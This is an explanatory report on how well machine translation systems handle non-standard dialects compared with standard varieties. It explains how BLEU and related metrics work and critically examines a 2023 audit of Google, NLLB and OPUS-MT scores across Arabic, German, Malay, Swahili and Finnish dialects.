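# Machine translation of non-standard dialects: what BLEU scores show about the gap with standard varieties

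## Language varieties, translation systems and the BLEU score

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one language into another. Its quality varies between languages and between varieties of the same language. A system that translates Standard German well may do badly on Swiss German, and the "Arabic" in a service's language menu is usually the written standard, which people in Casablanca and Baghdad don't generally speak at home. The dialect gap is the difference in a system's translation quality between the standard form of a language and one of its dialects. Most studies measure it with BLEU, an automatic score based on the word sequences a system's output shares with a human translation.

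A lower BLEU score for a dialect can mean that the system translates the dialect worse. It can also result from how BLEU is calculated, from the choice of test sentences, or from treating a variety that is closer to a separate language as a dialect.

### Standard and non-standard varieties

A variety is any form of a language that a community of speakers shares, whether it is called a dialect or a language. The standard variety is the one that schools, government and publishing support, and it has dictionaries and a fixed spelling. A non-standard variety, or dialect, is a regional or vernacular form without that support, often without fixed spelling. Its rules are as regular as those of the standard, but schools do not teach them.

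*Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages* (Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen, 2023), which compares translation quality across 30 dialects of seven languages, also defines a standard dialect as one that government and education support. *DIALECTBENCH* (Faisal, Ahia and colleagues, 2024), a collection of tests covering 281 varieties, instead sorts varieties into 40 clusters by common ancestry and chooses one well-resourced variety to represent each cluster, usually the one with the most speakers. The two criteria mostly select the same variety, but they could select different ones where a widely written variety has little official backing.

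Spelling affects translation tests more than one might expect. Aepli, Amrhein and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography*, describe how Swiss German writers each follow their own spelling habits. In one of their examples, two translations that native speakers both rated as perfect spell "six" as *Sechs* and *Sächs*, and "because of" as *wäge* and *wäg*. Mexican and Argentinian Spanish, by contrast, each have settled conventions that their writers share, as do Brazilian and European Portuguese. This report does not count a difference in quality between two such standards as a dialect gap, although studies often print both kinds of difference in one table.

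In many communities, people use a standard variety for writing, school, news and formal speech, and a dialect at home and in the street. Linguists call this diglossia. Charles Ferguson gave the term its modern sense in 1959, with Arabic and Swiss German among his four cases. Under diglossia, nearly all older written text is in the standard, even where almost everyone speaks the dialect, so a translation system trained on written text has little dialect to learn from. The division is less strict online. Arabic speakers now often write casual messages in dialect, and Kantharuban and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that dialect is more common than the standard in personal chat. Translation systems therefore do receive dialect as written input, although few dictionaries or schoolbooks exist for its written form.

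### Arabic, German, Malay and Swahili

Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) is the language of news, schooling and official writing across the Arab world. People learn it at school, but their mother tongues are the spoken varieties of Arabic. These differ from MSA and from each other in everyday vocabulary and grammar, enough that a Moroccan and an Iraqi may have trouble understanding each other. Researchers usually group them by region (Maghrebi, Egyptian, Levantine, Gulf, Iraqi), though some test sets separate them by country or city. Arabic has by far the most dialect test data of the four languages.

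Standard German is the written language of Germany, Austria and German-speaking Switzerland. People of all classes in German-speaking Switzerland use Swiss German in everyday speech. It is a continuum of local forms with no clear borders between them. Aepli and colleagues found that no professional translators for Swiss German exist, so they recruited people who had worked on similar projects to produce reference translations into the dialects of Bern and Zurich. Low German is spoken in northern Germany and the Netherlands. It never went through the sound changes that shaped Standard German, so it has *Water* where Standard German has *Wasser*. Germany protects it as a regional language, and many linguists class it as a separate language.

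Standard Malay is an official language of Malaysia, Brunei and Singapore. Indonesian is a second standard with the same origin, but translation research usually treats it as a separate language. Vernacular Malay covers the everyday spoken forms, which drop or change much of the formal grammar. Moluccan Malay grew out of the Malay spoken by traders in the Moluccas, islands in eastern Indonesia. Linguists often describe it as a creole, a language that arose from contact between speakers of different languages.

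Coastal Swahili is spoken on the East African coast, and the standard Swahili used in Tanzania and Kenya is based on the speech of Zanzibar. Congolese Swahili is spoken in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo and has borrowings from French and local languages.

Several of these "dialects" also appear in reference works as languages. The international code list ISO 639-3 has separate entries for Low German, Swiss German and Congo Swahili, but it also has them for Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, so having a code does not settle whether a variety is a language or a dialect. Faisal and colleagues avoid the choice by calling every member of a cluster a variety. The choice still affects how to interpret a gap in scores. A low score on Low German may reflect the problems of small languages with little text as much as those of dialects of a big language, and averaging it with the score for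 a mild regional form of Arabic mixes two different problems.

### Translation systems and directions

Commercial translation services run on the company's computers, so the company can replace the model at any time. It can also offer several models at once, as Google Cloud does with its standard neural translation model and a newer language model built on Gemini and tuned for translation. A score for "Google" therefore applies only to the model tested and the date of the test. Kantharuban and colleagues tested the standard neural model in 2023.

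Anyone can download an open translation model, so researchers can run the same version again years later and train it further on dialect text. The best known in dialect research is No Language Left Behind (NLLB), which Meta released in 2022 for about 200 languages, with separate labels for several Arabic varieties. Kantharuban and colleagues used a reduced version with 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and Faisal and colleagues used that size and one with 1.3 billion. Both are far smaller than the largest NLLB model, so their scores may understate what NLLB can do. OPUS-MT, from the University of Helsinki, is a family of smaller models trained on public data.

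General language models, such as Gemini or the GPT models behind ChatGPT, can translate on request, though they were not built only for translation. Users can describe the variety they want in words, for instance "Arabic as people speak it in Tunis", whereas a translation model has them pick a language from a fixed list. The older literature uses the terms loosely. Kantharuban and colleagues, for example, count NLLB among the "large language models" because it is also a large multilingual network trained on web text.

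Each system can be tested in two directions, out of the dialect and into it. The other language is English unless the text names another. A system translating out of the dialect must handle unfamiliar words and spellings, but its output is ordinary English, and Aepli and colleagues accept the established evaluation methods for this case. Translating into the dialect requires a model that has learned to produce it and some way for the user to request it. Kantharuban and colleagues found steeper gaps in this direction. They explain that a model may handle some dialect in its input, but nothing indicates to it that the user wants output in anything other than the dominant variety. For example, a system without a label for Low German will produce Standard German, even if it can translate Low German input well.

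### How BLEU works

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002, in *BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation*. The name stands for "bilingual evaluation understudy" because the score stands in for human judges, who are slow and expensive. An evaluation requires a set of source sentences, the system's translation of each, and at least one human translation of each, called the reference. BLEU compares the system's translation only with the reference, not with the source sentence.

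The comparison uses n-grams, which are sequences of *n* neighbouring words. The sentence "the cat sleeps" contains three 1-grams (the single words), two 2-grams ("the cat", "cat sleeps") and one 3-gram. For each *n* from 1 to 4, BLEU computes the n-gram precision pₙ, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Roughly, p₁ shows whether the output has the right vocabulary, and p₂ to p₄ show whether the words are in the right order.

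BLEU clips its n-gram counts so that repeating a word doesn't inflate the score. Each n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric* gives the example of the output "the the the cat mat" and the reference "the cat is on the mat". All five words of the output occur in the reference, but "the" occurs there only twice, so the third "the" doesn't count and the unigram precision p₁ is 4/5 instead of 5/5.

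BLEU then combines the four precisions by taking their geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product. Unequal precisions give a lower score than equal ones with the same arithmetic mean, and if any of the four is zero, the whole score is zero.

Precision alone would reward very short outputs. A system that wrote only the three or four words it was sure of could have perfect precision. BLEU therefore multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP. With *c* for the length of the output and *r* for the length of the reference, both in words, the full formula is

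$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times \text{BP} \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1 - r/c}\right)$$

An output at least as long as the reference has a BP of 1, which leaves its score unchanged. Below that length, the penalty grows quickly. The factor of 100 is a convention, and some software reports the same score between 0 and 1.

### A worked example

The same Google Cloud guide supplies a good sentence for working through the formula by hand. The reference is:

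> The NASA Opportunity rover is battling a massive dust storm on Mars.

The system's output is:

> A NASA rover is fighting a massive storm on Mars.

BLEU counts the full stop as a word, so the reference has 13 words and the output 11. Matching is case-sensitive, so "A" at the start of the output does not match "a" in the reference.

| n | n-grams in the output | Matches in the reference | Precision |
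|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 9 (all but "A" and "fighting") | 0.818 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 ("rover is", "a massive", "storm on", "on Mars", "Mars .") | 0.500 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 ("storm on Mars", "on Mars .") | 0.222 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 ("storm on Mars .") | 0.125 |

The product of the four precisions is about 0.0114, and its fourth root is 0.327. The brevity penalty is e^(1 − 13/11), or 0.834. Multiplying the two gives 0.272, a BLEU score of 27.

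This score is low for a translation that gets the story right. Most of the loss comes from one synonym. If the system had written "battling" instead of "fighting", the precisions would have been 10/11, 7/10, 5/9 and 3/8, and the score would have been 50. A word in the middle of a sentence belongs to one 1-gram, two 2-grams, three 3-grams and four 4-grams, so a single mismatch can stop ten n-grams from matching. BLEU gives no partial credit for a near miss, so a synonym, a wrong word and a correct word in an unexpected spelling all lower the score by the same amount. This makes free spelling a problem for tests of translation into a dialect.

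Google Cloud also scores a second translation of the sentence, "The Opportunity rover is combating a big sandstorm on Mars." It is about as good as the first, but its BLEU score is zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference.

For this reason, BLEU is a score for a whole test set, the corpus. The software adds up the matches and the n-grams over all sentences before it divides, multiplies and applies the penalty. For a corpus of just these two outputs, each with the same reference, the pooled precisions would be 17/22, 9/20, 4/18 and 1/16, and the corpus score would be 22. The average of the two sentence scores would be under 14. Over a thousand or more sentences, chance mismatches in wording partly cancel out, and BLEU becomes a usable but crude measure of whether one system is better than another. Mismatches cancel out less well when the same kind recurs throughout the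 test set, as happens when the system and the reference follow different spelling habits.

Google Cloud publishes a rough scale for interpreting corpus BLEU scores. It describes translations scoring below 10 as almost useless, those scoring 20 to 29 as giving the gist but with significant grammatical errors, and those scoring 30 to 40 as understandable to good. The scale is useful for a first impression, but it does not account for the target language or the number of reference translations, both of which can change a score substantially.

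### Settings, SacreBLEU and the other scores

BLEU scores depend on settings that papers do not always report. Software must first split a text into words, which is called tokenization, and different rules for punctuation or compounds change the n-grams. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored the same system output under several common treatments of the text. For German to English, the score ranged from 31.2 to 33.0. Ignoring capital letters raised the highest score to 34.2.

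The number of references matters more. An output is more likely to match a reference when there are several human translations to compare it with. Post scored one English–Finnish system at 22.04 with one reference and at 25.25 with two. On some older Arabic–English test sets with four references, systems scored in the high 40s and later the low 50s. A dialect score from a test with one reference will look very low beside those, for reasons unrelated to the dialect.

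Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a free program that is now the standard tool. It applies its own fixed tokenization, fetches the references for common test sets, and prints a "signature" that records the settings. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, treats two SacreBLEU scores as comparable when their signatures are identical. It also shows that heavier text processing can raise BLEU by several points, and that many papers omit the signature. A difference of one or two points between a dialect and its standard variety is therefore too small to interpret when the scores come from separate papers.

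Dialect studies report a few other scores beside BLEU.

**spBLEU** is BLEU computed on word pieces instead of words. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) introduced it. It uses one tokenizer, with 256,000 pieces learned from text in all 101 of the benchmark's languages, so researchers don't need special rules for each language.

**chrF++** works mainly on characters. *CHRF++* (Popović, 2017) defines the score as a combination of matches of up to six characters and matches of single words and word pairs. The score gives twice as much weight to how much of the reference the output covers as to how much of the output is correct. A word with one different letter still earns partial credit. chrF, the score that chrF++ extends, uses only the character matches.

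COMET is a neural model that predicts how a human would rate a translation. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) trained it on past human judgements, using the source sentence, the machine translation and a reference translation as input. It agreed with human rankings better than BLEU did in every translation direction they tested from English, all into standard languages. For English to German, agreement was 0.43 for their best version and 0.25 for BLEU, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

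### When two BLEU scores can be compared

BLEU scores are directly comparable only when they come from the same sentences, with the same references, target language and settings. Google Cloud's *Evaluate translation models* gives the example that a score of 50 from English to German is not comparable to a score of 50 from Japanese to English. Languages differ in how many words they use for the same content and in how many forms each word takes. When a language packs more into each word, the output has fewer words to match, and each is harder to match exactly. Microsoft's *What is a BLEU score?* also requires the same translation engine. Researchers reasonably ignore this last condition, because the main use of BLEU is to rank different engines on one test.

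In the FLORES-101 results, one model averaged about 20 spBLEU when translating into English and about 16 when translating from English into the other languages. The paper describes this as much worse performance out of English. That is probably right in part, because the model had seen a great deal of English. But the two averages are based on references in different languages, and a shared tokenizer does not make those references equally hard to match. The scores alone therefore do not show how much of the four-point difference is due to translation quality.

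When a test contains the same sentences in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and in the dialects, BLEU scores can be compared across varieties for translation into English, but not for translation from English. If a system translates the MSA and Moroccan versions into English, both outputs are scored against the same English reference, so a lower score for Moroccan suggests that the system has trouble with the Moroccan input. If it translates from English into MSA and Moroccan Arabic, each output needs its own reference. A score of 30 for MSA and 15 for Moroccan would then not show that the Moroccan translation is half as good. Two systems that translate into Moroccan can still be compared with each other, because both are scored against the same reference.

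If the test sentences differ between varieties, the gap in BLEU scores can overstate or understate the difference in translation quality. Even within a single variety, a system can score very differently on everyday phrases from volunteers and on newspaper paragraphs.

Studies that compare many languages often use a score ratio, which is the dialect's BLEU as a percentage of the standard variety's BLEU for the same system and translation direction. If a system scores 36 translating from Standard German and 18 translating from Swiss German, the ratio is 50%. Kantharuban and colleagues call this "BLEU %". In one part of their paper they divide by the best-performing dialect's score, and in another they describe the measure as a percentage of the standard variety's score. The two match only when the standard variety scores highest. Faisal and colleagues instead report the shortfall, which is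 also 50% in this example.

The ratio makes it easier to compare a gap in Swahili with a gap in Arabic, because each dialect is measured against the standard variety of its own language. However, it hides how high the scores were. A fall from 4 to 2 and a fall from 40 to 20 both give 50%, though in the first case the system was of little use even before the fall. The ratio also does not solve the problem of comparing scores based on different references. For translation into the dialect, the two scores still come from references in two different varieties, so the ratio mixes the system's weakness in the dialect with whatever makes the dialect's references harder to match.

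## Tests of one commercial and two open systems across seven languages

In 2023, Kantharuban and colleagues ran the same three translation systems, one commercial and two open, on 30 varieties of seven languages, in both directions. Earlier dialect studies had mostly covered one language or a few, which made it hard to tell whether a gap came from the language or the system. The audit's main weakness is that its test sentences differ between varieties in four of the seven languages and in part of the Arabic material.

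The scores reflect the systems available in 2023. Google has since added a newer translation model, and the University of Helsinki has released a far better one for Swahili.

### Systems, varieties and test sentences

Kantharuban and colleagues used Google's standard neural translation model, the commercial system, through the Google Cloud API. The open systems were OPUS-MT and the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB. The researchers would have preferred the largest version of each model but lacked the computing power. They also argue that smaller models are closer to what many dialect speakers can afford to run.

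The audit included OPUS-MT as a contrast to the other two systems because it is a smaller academic system that covers many languages with some loss of quality. It describes OPUS-MT as a single model, but the OPUS-MT family has separate models for different language pairs and groups, and the audit does not name the ones it used. This makes some of the OPUS-MT results hard to interpret, especially those for Swahili and Low German.

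Arabic accounts for 16 of the 30 varieties: MSA and 15 dialects, sorted by country. German and Malay have three varieties each, and Finnish, Swahili, Mandarin and Portuguese have two each. The second Finnish variety is Kven, which is spoken by a minority in northern Norway and recognised by Norway as a separate language. The Mandarin varieties (mainland China and Taiwan) and the Portuguese varieties (Brazil and Portugal) are all standards. That leaves 21 non-standard varieties.

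Each language is paired with English, because there was too little data for other pairs. The Arabic sentences come from *AraBench* (Sajjad, Abdelali and colleagues, 2020), which combines travel phrases, weblogs, broadcasts and Bible passages. The Mandarin and Portuguese sentences come from Wikipedia articles. For Finnish, German, Malay and Swahili, Kantharuban and colleagues used Tatoeba, a website where volunteers write sentences and translate each other's.

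Where a system had no language label for a dialect, the researchers chose the closest one available. They scored every output with BLEU and a neural measure of similarity in meaning.

### Translation out of the dialect

The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English for six of the 15 Arabic dialects and for all varieties of German, Malay, Swahili and Finnish. Score ratios are in brackets.

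| Variety | Google | NLLB (600M) | OPUS-MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | 47.64 | 43.71 | 26.22 |
| Omani Arabic | 46.78 (98%) | 45.07 (103%) | 20.05 (76%) |
| Egyptian Arabic | 36.44 (76%) | 39.06 (89%) | 9.00 (34%) |
| Iraqi Arabic | 33.38 (70%) | 37.37 (85%) | 10.16 (39%) |
| Lebanese Arabic | 26.76 (56%) | 37.22 (85%) | 8.02 (31%) |
| Moroccan Arabic | 19.69 (41%) | 34.99 (80%) | 6.45 (25%) |
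| Tunisian Arabic | 17.29 (36%) | 30.70 (70%) | 6.23 (24%) |
| Standard German | 50.10 | 53.28 | 39.78 |
| Swiss German | 29.85 (60%) | 17.02 (32%) | 18.76 (47%) |
| Low German | 17.28 (34%) | 25.53 (48%) | 30.90 (78%) |
| Standard Malay | 47.98 | 46.81 | 27.86 |
| Vernacular Malay | 33.74 (70%) | 36.58 (78%) | 16.76 (60%) |
| Moluccan Malay | 17.11 (36%) | 12.03 (26%) | 9.03 (32%) |
| Coastal Swahili | 50.15 | 41.79 | 2.52 |
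| Congolese Swahili | 35.40 (71%) | 34.11 (82%) | 2.84 (113%) |
| Standard Finnish | 53.58 | 54.10 | 35.61 |
| Kven | 22.19 (41%) | 17.24 (32%) | 20.13 (57%) |

On Google, all 21 dialects score below their standard variety, but by very different amounts. Omani Arabic is within one point of MSA, while Tunisian Arabic scores little more than a third as high as MSA. Google's average over the 15 Arabic dialects is 33.3, or 70% of its MSA score, and Iraqi is one of the few close to that average. Tunisian, Moroccan and Algerian score lowest, all under 23.

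Google's Swiss German score of 29.85 falls just short of "understandable to good" on the rough scale the company publishes. A reader would get the gist but have trouble with the grammar. The scores for Low German and Moluccan Malay are about 17, so a reader might not get even the gist.

Google leads on MSA, four points ahead of NLLB, but NLLB scores higher on every Arabic dialect except Omani, 14 of the 15. NLLB's lead is largest on the dialects where Google scores lowest, at 15 points on Moroccan, 13 on Tunisian and 10 on Lebanese. In 2023, a small free model was therefore probably a better choice than Google's paid service for translating Moroccan Arabic into English. A likely reason for NLLB's lead is that Meta treated several Arabic varieties as separate languages when it built the model and gathered training text for each, though the audit doesn't test this.

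Outside Arabic, neither Google nor NLLB is clearly ahead. Google does better on Swiss German, Kven, Moluccan Malay and, by about a point, Congolese Swahili. NLLB does better on Low German and Vernacular Malay.

OPUS-MT is the weakest system on every standard variety and on all the Arabic dialects, but it has the best score on Low German, 30.90 against 25.53 for NLLB and 17.28 for Google. This is probably because its Helsinki developers train on public collections in which Low German has its own language code. At least one of their models, the West Germanic *opus-mt-tc-big-gmw-gmw*, lists Low German but not Swiss German. If the audit used that model or a similar one, that would also explain why OPUS-MT keeps 78% of its Standard German score on Low German but only 47% on Swiss German.

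The OPUS-MT scores for Swahili cannot be used to measure a dialect gap. The system fails on both the coastal variety (2.52) and the Congolese one (2.84), so the 113% ratio between them is meaningless. At least one other Helsinki model had the same weakness. Helsinki-NLP's *opus-mt-en-bnt*, a 2020 model for translation from English into Bantu languages, scores 41.1 into Zulu and 1.7 into Swahili on Tatoeba sentences. A later model, Helsinki-NLP's *opus-mt-tc-bible-big-bnt-deu_eng_fra_por_spa*, scores 45.9 from Swahili into English on a Tatoeba test, close to Google's score in the audit. The results in the "OPUS-MT" column therefore depend heavily on which OPUS-MT model the researchers chose.

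### Translation into the dialect

In the other direction, the scores for the standard varieties mostly stay high and the scores for the dialects collapse.

| Variety | Google | NLLB (600M) | OPUS-MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | 22.07 | 14.64 | 5.72 |
| Omani Arabic | 19.77 (90%) | 13.68 (93%) | 9.40 (164%) |
| Egyptian Arabic | 4.81 (22%) | 3.12 (21%) | 1.34 (23%) |
| Iraqi Arabic | 3.94 (18%) | 2.82 (19%) | 3.97 (69%) |
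| Lebanese Arabic | 2.39 (11%) | 1.23 (8%) | 0.55 (10%) |
| Moroccan Arabic | 2.91 (13%) | 2.08 (14%) | 0.71 (12%) |
| Tunisian Arabic | 2.08 (9%) | 1.35 (9%) | 0.83 (15%) |
| Standard German | 51.01 | 44.88 | 26.30 |
| Swiss German | 2.92 (6%) | 2.56 (6%) | 3.02 (11%) |
| Low German | 1.78 (3%) | 1.66 (4%) | 1.49 (6%) |
| Standard Malay | 43.61 | 35.27 | 22.86 |
| Vernacular Malay | 6.95 (16%) | 6.88 (20%) | 4.18 (18%) |
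| Moluccan Malay | 2.04 (5%) | 6.11 (17%) | 5.89 (26%) |
| Coastal Swahili | 42.94 | 32.35 | 0.25 |
| Congolese Swahili | 20.48 (48%) | 17.58 (54%) | 0.54 (216%) |
| Standard Finnish | 41.18 | 31.95 | 21.40 |
| Kven | 5.23 (13%) | 8.35 (26%) | 10.38 (49%) |

Google scores 51 BLEU into Standard German and 3 into Swiss German, probably because it was writing Standard German in both cases. Without a label for the dialect, a system answers in the standard variety, and BLEU then compares Standard German output with a Swiss German reference. The low score therefore probably does not show how well Google writes Swiss German.

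A correct Standard German translation of "I have no time." is *Ich habe keine Zeit.* Someone in Zurich might write *Ich ha kei Ziit.* The two sentences share only *Ich* and the full stop, and no two neighbouring words match. Scoring one against the other therefore gives a BLEU score of zero, though readers in Zurich would understand both. Over a whole test set, a few sequences match by chance and lift the score to 2 or 3.

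A score of this kind measures how much the standard variety overlaps with the dialect in writing, so the differences between the three systems on Low German (1.78, 1.66 and 1.49) do not show which one translates it better. The score should also be higher where the dialect sentences resemble the standard, and the exceptions in the table fit this. Google's score into Omani Arabic is 90% of its MSA score, and its score into Congolese Swahili is 48% of its score into coastal Swahili. Google also translates fairly well from both dialects.

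The same effect appears in a milder form between the two standard varieties of Portuguese. Google's score for European Portuguese is 83% of its score for Brazilian Portuguese when translating from Portuguese and 71% when translating into it, as one would expect from a system that writes Brazilian Portuguese by default.

Free spelling could also lower these scores, but it is unlikely to be the main cause for Low German. The developer of *opus-mt-en-nds* says the Low German on Tatoeba is North Low Saxon in a single spelling system. That developer's model reached 39.5 BLEU into it after training on only 5,157 sentence pairs. The Helsinki model for West Germanic languages, which has a label for Low German, scores 16.9 on a Tatoeba set. A system that writes Low German can therefore match these references reasonably often. The audit's score of 1.49 for OPUS-MT suggests that the researchers used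 a model or a label that produced Standard German. Something similar may have happened with Congolese Swahili, which had its own Helsinki model, *opus-mt-en-swc*, from January 2020.

The missing label does not fully explain the gap in Arabic. NLLB has labels for regional dialects of Arabic, and Kantharuban and colleagues used them, but its scores into the 15 dialects still average only 25% of its score into MSA, the same ratio as Google's. NLLB may write something close to MSA even when given the Moroccan label, or it may write good Moroccan in a different spelling from the reference. BLEU does not separate these two cases, although they are very different for a Moroccan reader.

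### Do better systems have wider gaps?

Kantharuban and colleagues conclude from these scores that systems that do better on the standard variety drop more steeply on the dialects, and that "more training data does not solve the dialect gap, it makes it worse". If that were a general rule, ordinary progress in machine translation would increase the inequality between speakers of standard and non-standard varieties.

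Translation out of the dialect is the best test because all the systems attempt it. The next table shows each system's score on the standard variety and its average score ratio for the dialects of that language. It leaves out OPUS-MT on Swahili.

| Language (number of dialects) | Google | NLLB (600M) | OPUS-MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish (1) | 53.6, ratio 41% | 54.1, ratio 32% | 35.6, ratio 57% |
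| German (2) | 50.1, ratio 47% | 53.3, ratio 40% | 39.8, ratio 62% |
| Swahili (1) | 50.2, ratio 71% | 41.8, ratio 82% | – |
| Malay (2) | 48.0, ratio 53% | 46.8, ratio 52% | 27.9, ratio 46% |
| Arabic (15) | 47.6, ratio 70% | 43.7, ratio 87% | 26.2, ratio 39% |

Finnish, the researchers' main example, fits the claim, since systems that score higher on Standard Finnish have lower ratios for Kven. German fits on average but not for every dialect. On Low German, Google has a wider gap than NLLB although it scores lower on Standard German, and on Swiss German, OPUS-MT has a wider gap than Google.

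Malay and Arabic go against the claim that systems stronger on the standard variety have wider dialect gaps. In both, OPUS-MT is by far the weakest system on the standard variety and also has the widest average gap. Egyptian Arabic reaches 76% of the MSA score on Google, 89% on NLLB and 34% on OPUS-MT. The order is the same in BLEU points, with Egyptian 11 points below MSA on Google, 5 on NLLB and 17 on OPUS-MT. The comparison between Google and NLLB alone fits the claim on all 15 Arabic dialects. But Arabic accounts for 15 of the 21 non-standard varieties in the audit, which makes it too large an exception for a general rule.

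The scores into the dialect seem to support the claim better, but much of that support comes from how the gap is calculated. If no system writes Swiss German, all of them score about 3 on it, and any improvement in the Standard German score widens the gap. The score into Standard German rises from 26 with OPUS-MT to 51 with Google, while the score into Swiss German stays at about 3, so the ratio of the Swiss German score to the Standard German score drops from 11% to 6%. Swiss German speakers are no worse off with Google than with OPUS-MT, but they get none of the improvement.

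Google has a wider gap between standard and dialect than OPUS-MT on both Finnish and German, but the effect on dialect speakers differs. Google scores slightly higher than OPUS-MT when translating Kven into English (22 against 20) and much higher on Standard Finnish (54 against 36), so both groups gain, though speakers of the standard gain more. On German, Google scores 10 points higher than OPUS-MT on the standard but 14 points lower on Low German, so a Low German speaker who switched to Google, the system with the better reputation, would get worse translations.

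Comparing the three systems cannot show the effect of more training data, because they also differ in size, design, date and choice of languages. The researchers' example is Mandarin, where the scores for mainland and Taiwanese text are within a point of each other on NLLB and OPUS-MT and about four points apart on Google, which scores highest on both varieties. Both are standards, so the example is not about a dialect gap. Isolating the effect of data requires training the same model on different amounts of it, as Kantharuban and colleagues did in a separate experiment.

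The audit does support the weaker conclusion that a high score on the standard variety does not guarantee a high score on its dialects. Google scored 50 on Standard German, 30 on Swiss German and 17 on Low German.

### Different sentences for each variety

Kantharuban and colleagues note that they used one dataset for all varieties of a language. In Tatoeba, however, volunteers choose which sentences to add and translate, so the Swiss German sentences with English translations are a different selection from the Standard German ones. Swiss German may score lower because the system is worse at it, because the sentences happen to be harder, or because their English translations are looser.

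The researchers give no sizes for their test sets and do not discuss this problem, though they do warn that they left the Tatoeba data unfiltered and that some of it may carry wrong labels. They cite *The Tatoeba Translation Challenge* (2020), a project that turned the website's sentences into standard test sets. Its August 2021 release gives an idea of the sizes:

| Paired with English | Sentence pairs | English words per sentence |
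|---|---|---|
| Standard German | 17,565 | 8.5 |
| Low German | 2,500 | 7.0 |
| Swahili | 387 | 6.5 |
| Swiss German | 205 | 4.8 |

The Swiss German set contains fewer than 1,000 English words, about two printed pages. With so little text, a few sentences that happen to translate well or badly can move the score by several points, and the audit gives no margins of error. The 387 Swahili pairs may include both coastal and Congolese sentences, because *The Tatoeba Translation Challenge* groups related varieties under a common code where one exists. If the audit drew on similar material, its Congolese score is based on a few hundred sentences at most.

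The Swiss German test sentences are also little more than half as long as the Standard German ones. This could raise or lower the Swiss German score. Short sentences are often stock phrases, which a system may get exactly right, but they also contain few four-word sequences, so a single wrong word can leave none that match the reference.

Tatoeba could also favour the standard variety because its sentences are public, and a system trained on them will translate them better than new text. The Challenge kept Tatoeba sentences out of its training data, but Google does not publish what it trains on. If Google's model was trained on part of the collection, that part would have included far more Standard German than Swiss German, because Tatoeba has more of it, and the gap would look wider than it is.

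The choice of test sentences can affect BLEU scores as much as the choice of dialect. Sajjad and colleagues tested one MSA-trained system on several sets of MSA text, and it scored 16.9 on weblog sentences and 43.4 on travel phrases. On Egyptian Arabic, the same system's scores ranged from 14.0 to 34.5. Both differences are larger than most of the gaps between MSA and a dialect that the audit reports for Google.

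This affects the audit's Arabic scores too, although less than the Tatoeba ones. Much of the Arabic material consists of travel phrases that people in many cities translated from a common English list, but the rest varies from country to country. The available test sets range from 2,000 sentences for Algeria, Sudan and Yemen to just over 13,000 for Qatar, and about half of the Qatari sentences come from television. Kantharuban and colleagues do not state which parts they used or how they combined them. The mix probably explains why NLLB unexpectedly scores higher on Sudanese Arabic (46.40) than on MSA (43.71). The Sudanese material is all travel phrases, while the MSA material also includes weblogs, broadcasts and the Bible. On travel phrases alone, the system that Sajjad and colleagues trained scored higher from MSA (43.4) than from Sudanese (36.7).

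This problem does not affect comparisons between systems on a single dialect, because all three systems presumably translated the same sentences. OPUS-MT's lead on Low German and NLLB's lead on Moroccan Arabic therefore stand.

These comparisons also put a rough limit on how much of a gap harder sentences can explain. If the Low German sentences were simply harder than the Standard German ones, every system should lose a similar share of its score on them, but OPUS-MT loses 22%, NLLB 52% and Google 66%. Harder sentences account for about 22% at most, unless OPUS-MT is better at Low German than at Standard German, which is unlikely. The rest of Google's loss would then come from how it handles Low German. For Swiss German the limit is looser, because the smallest loss is Google's 40%. For Moluccan Malay even the best system loses 64%, and these scores cannot show how much of that comes from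 the sentences.

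## Tests that give every variety the same sentences

A same-content test uses one list of sentences, each written in the standard variety and in every dialect. All the versions can share one English reference, so a dialect cannot score lower because its sentences are harder or its English translations looser. That could happen with the 2023 audit's Tatoeba sentences. Translators still differ, though, and one who stays close to the standard's wording makes a dialect look easier for machines than it is.

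### Where the sentences come from

The tests built from dialect atlases cover the most places. To make a syntactic atlas, linguists ask people in many towns how they would say a sentence in their own dialect. *CODET* (Alam, Ahmadi and Anastasopoulos, 2023) turned three such atlases into translation tests. The Italian atlas has 792 questions and covers 439 varieties, the Swiss German one has 118 questions and covers 368 places, and the Basque one has 370 questions and covers 39 varieties from the French side of the border.

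Atlases have drawbacks as translation tests. Their questions are designed to bring out differences in grammar, so they are not typical of what people type into a translation service. The Basque researchers asked their questions in French, so there is no standard Basque version to compare the dialects with. The Swiss atlas's website mostly shows only the part of each sentence that differs from Standard German, so Alam and colleagues had to work out by hand where the dialect changes the standard sentence. The resulting sentences may contain more Standard German than a Swiss writer would use.

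Where no atlas existed, Alam and colleagues asked speakers to translate. For Bengali, speakers from five places in Bangladesh wrote each of 200 standard sentences, six or seven words long, as it sounds in their dialect. For Central Kurdish, speakers translated 300 lines of film dialogue, and the researchers then converted the spelling to the common Kurdish standard. As a result, only the Bengali test requires systems to handle spelling that follows no standard.

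Most of the Arabic evidence comes from MADAR, a collection that Houda Bouamor and colleagues published in 2018. Speakers from 25 Arab cities translated the same 2,000 English travel phrases, and those from Doha, Beirut, Cairo, Tunis and Rabat translated 10,000 more. AraBench, the collection of Arabic tests that Sajjad and colleagues assembled, includes MADAR and a smaller set of Egyptian weblog sentences that speakers of Palestinian, Jordanian, Syrian and Tunisian Arabic translated into their own dialects. Both sets also have an MSA version.

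TICO-19 is a set of 3,071 English sentences about COVID-19 that professionals translated into dozens of languages in 2020. It includes two varieties of a few languages, such as Ethiopian and Eritrean Tigrinya. A follow-up project added Congolese Swahili to the existing coastal Swahili.

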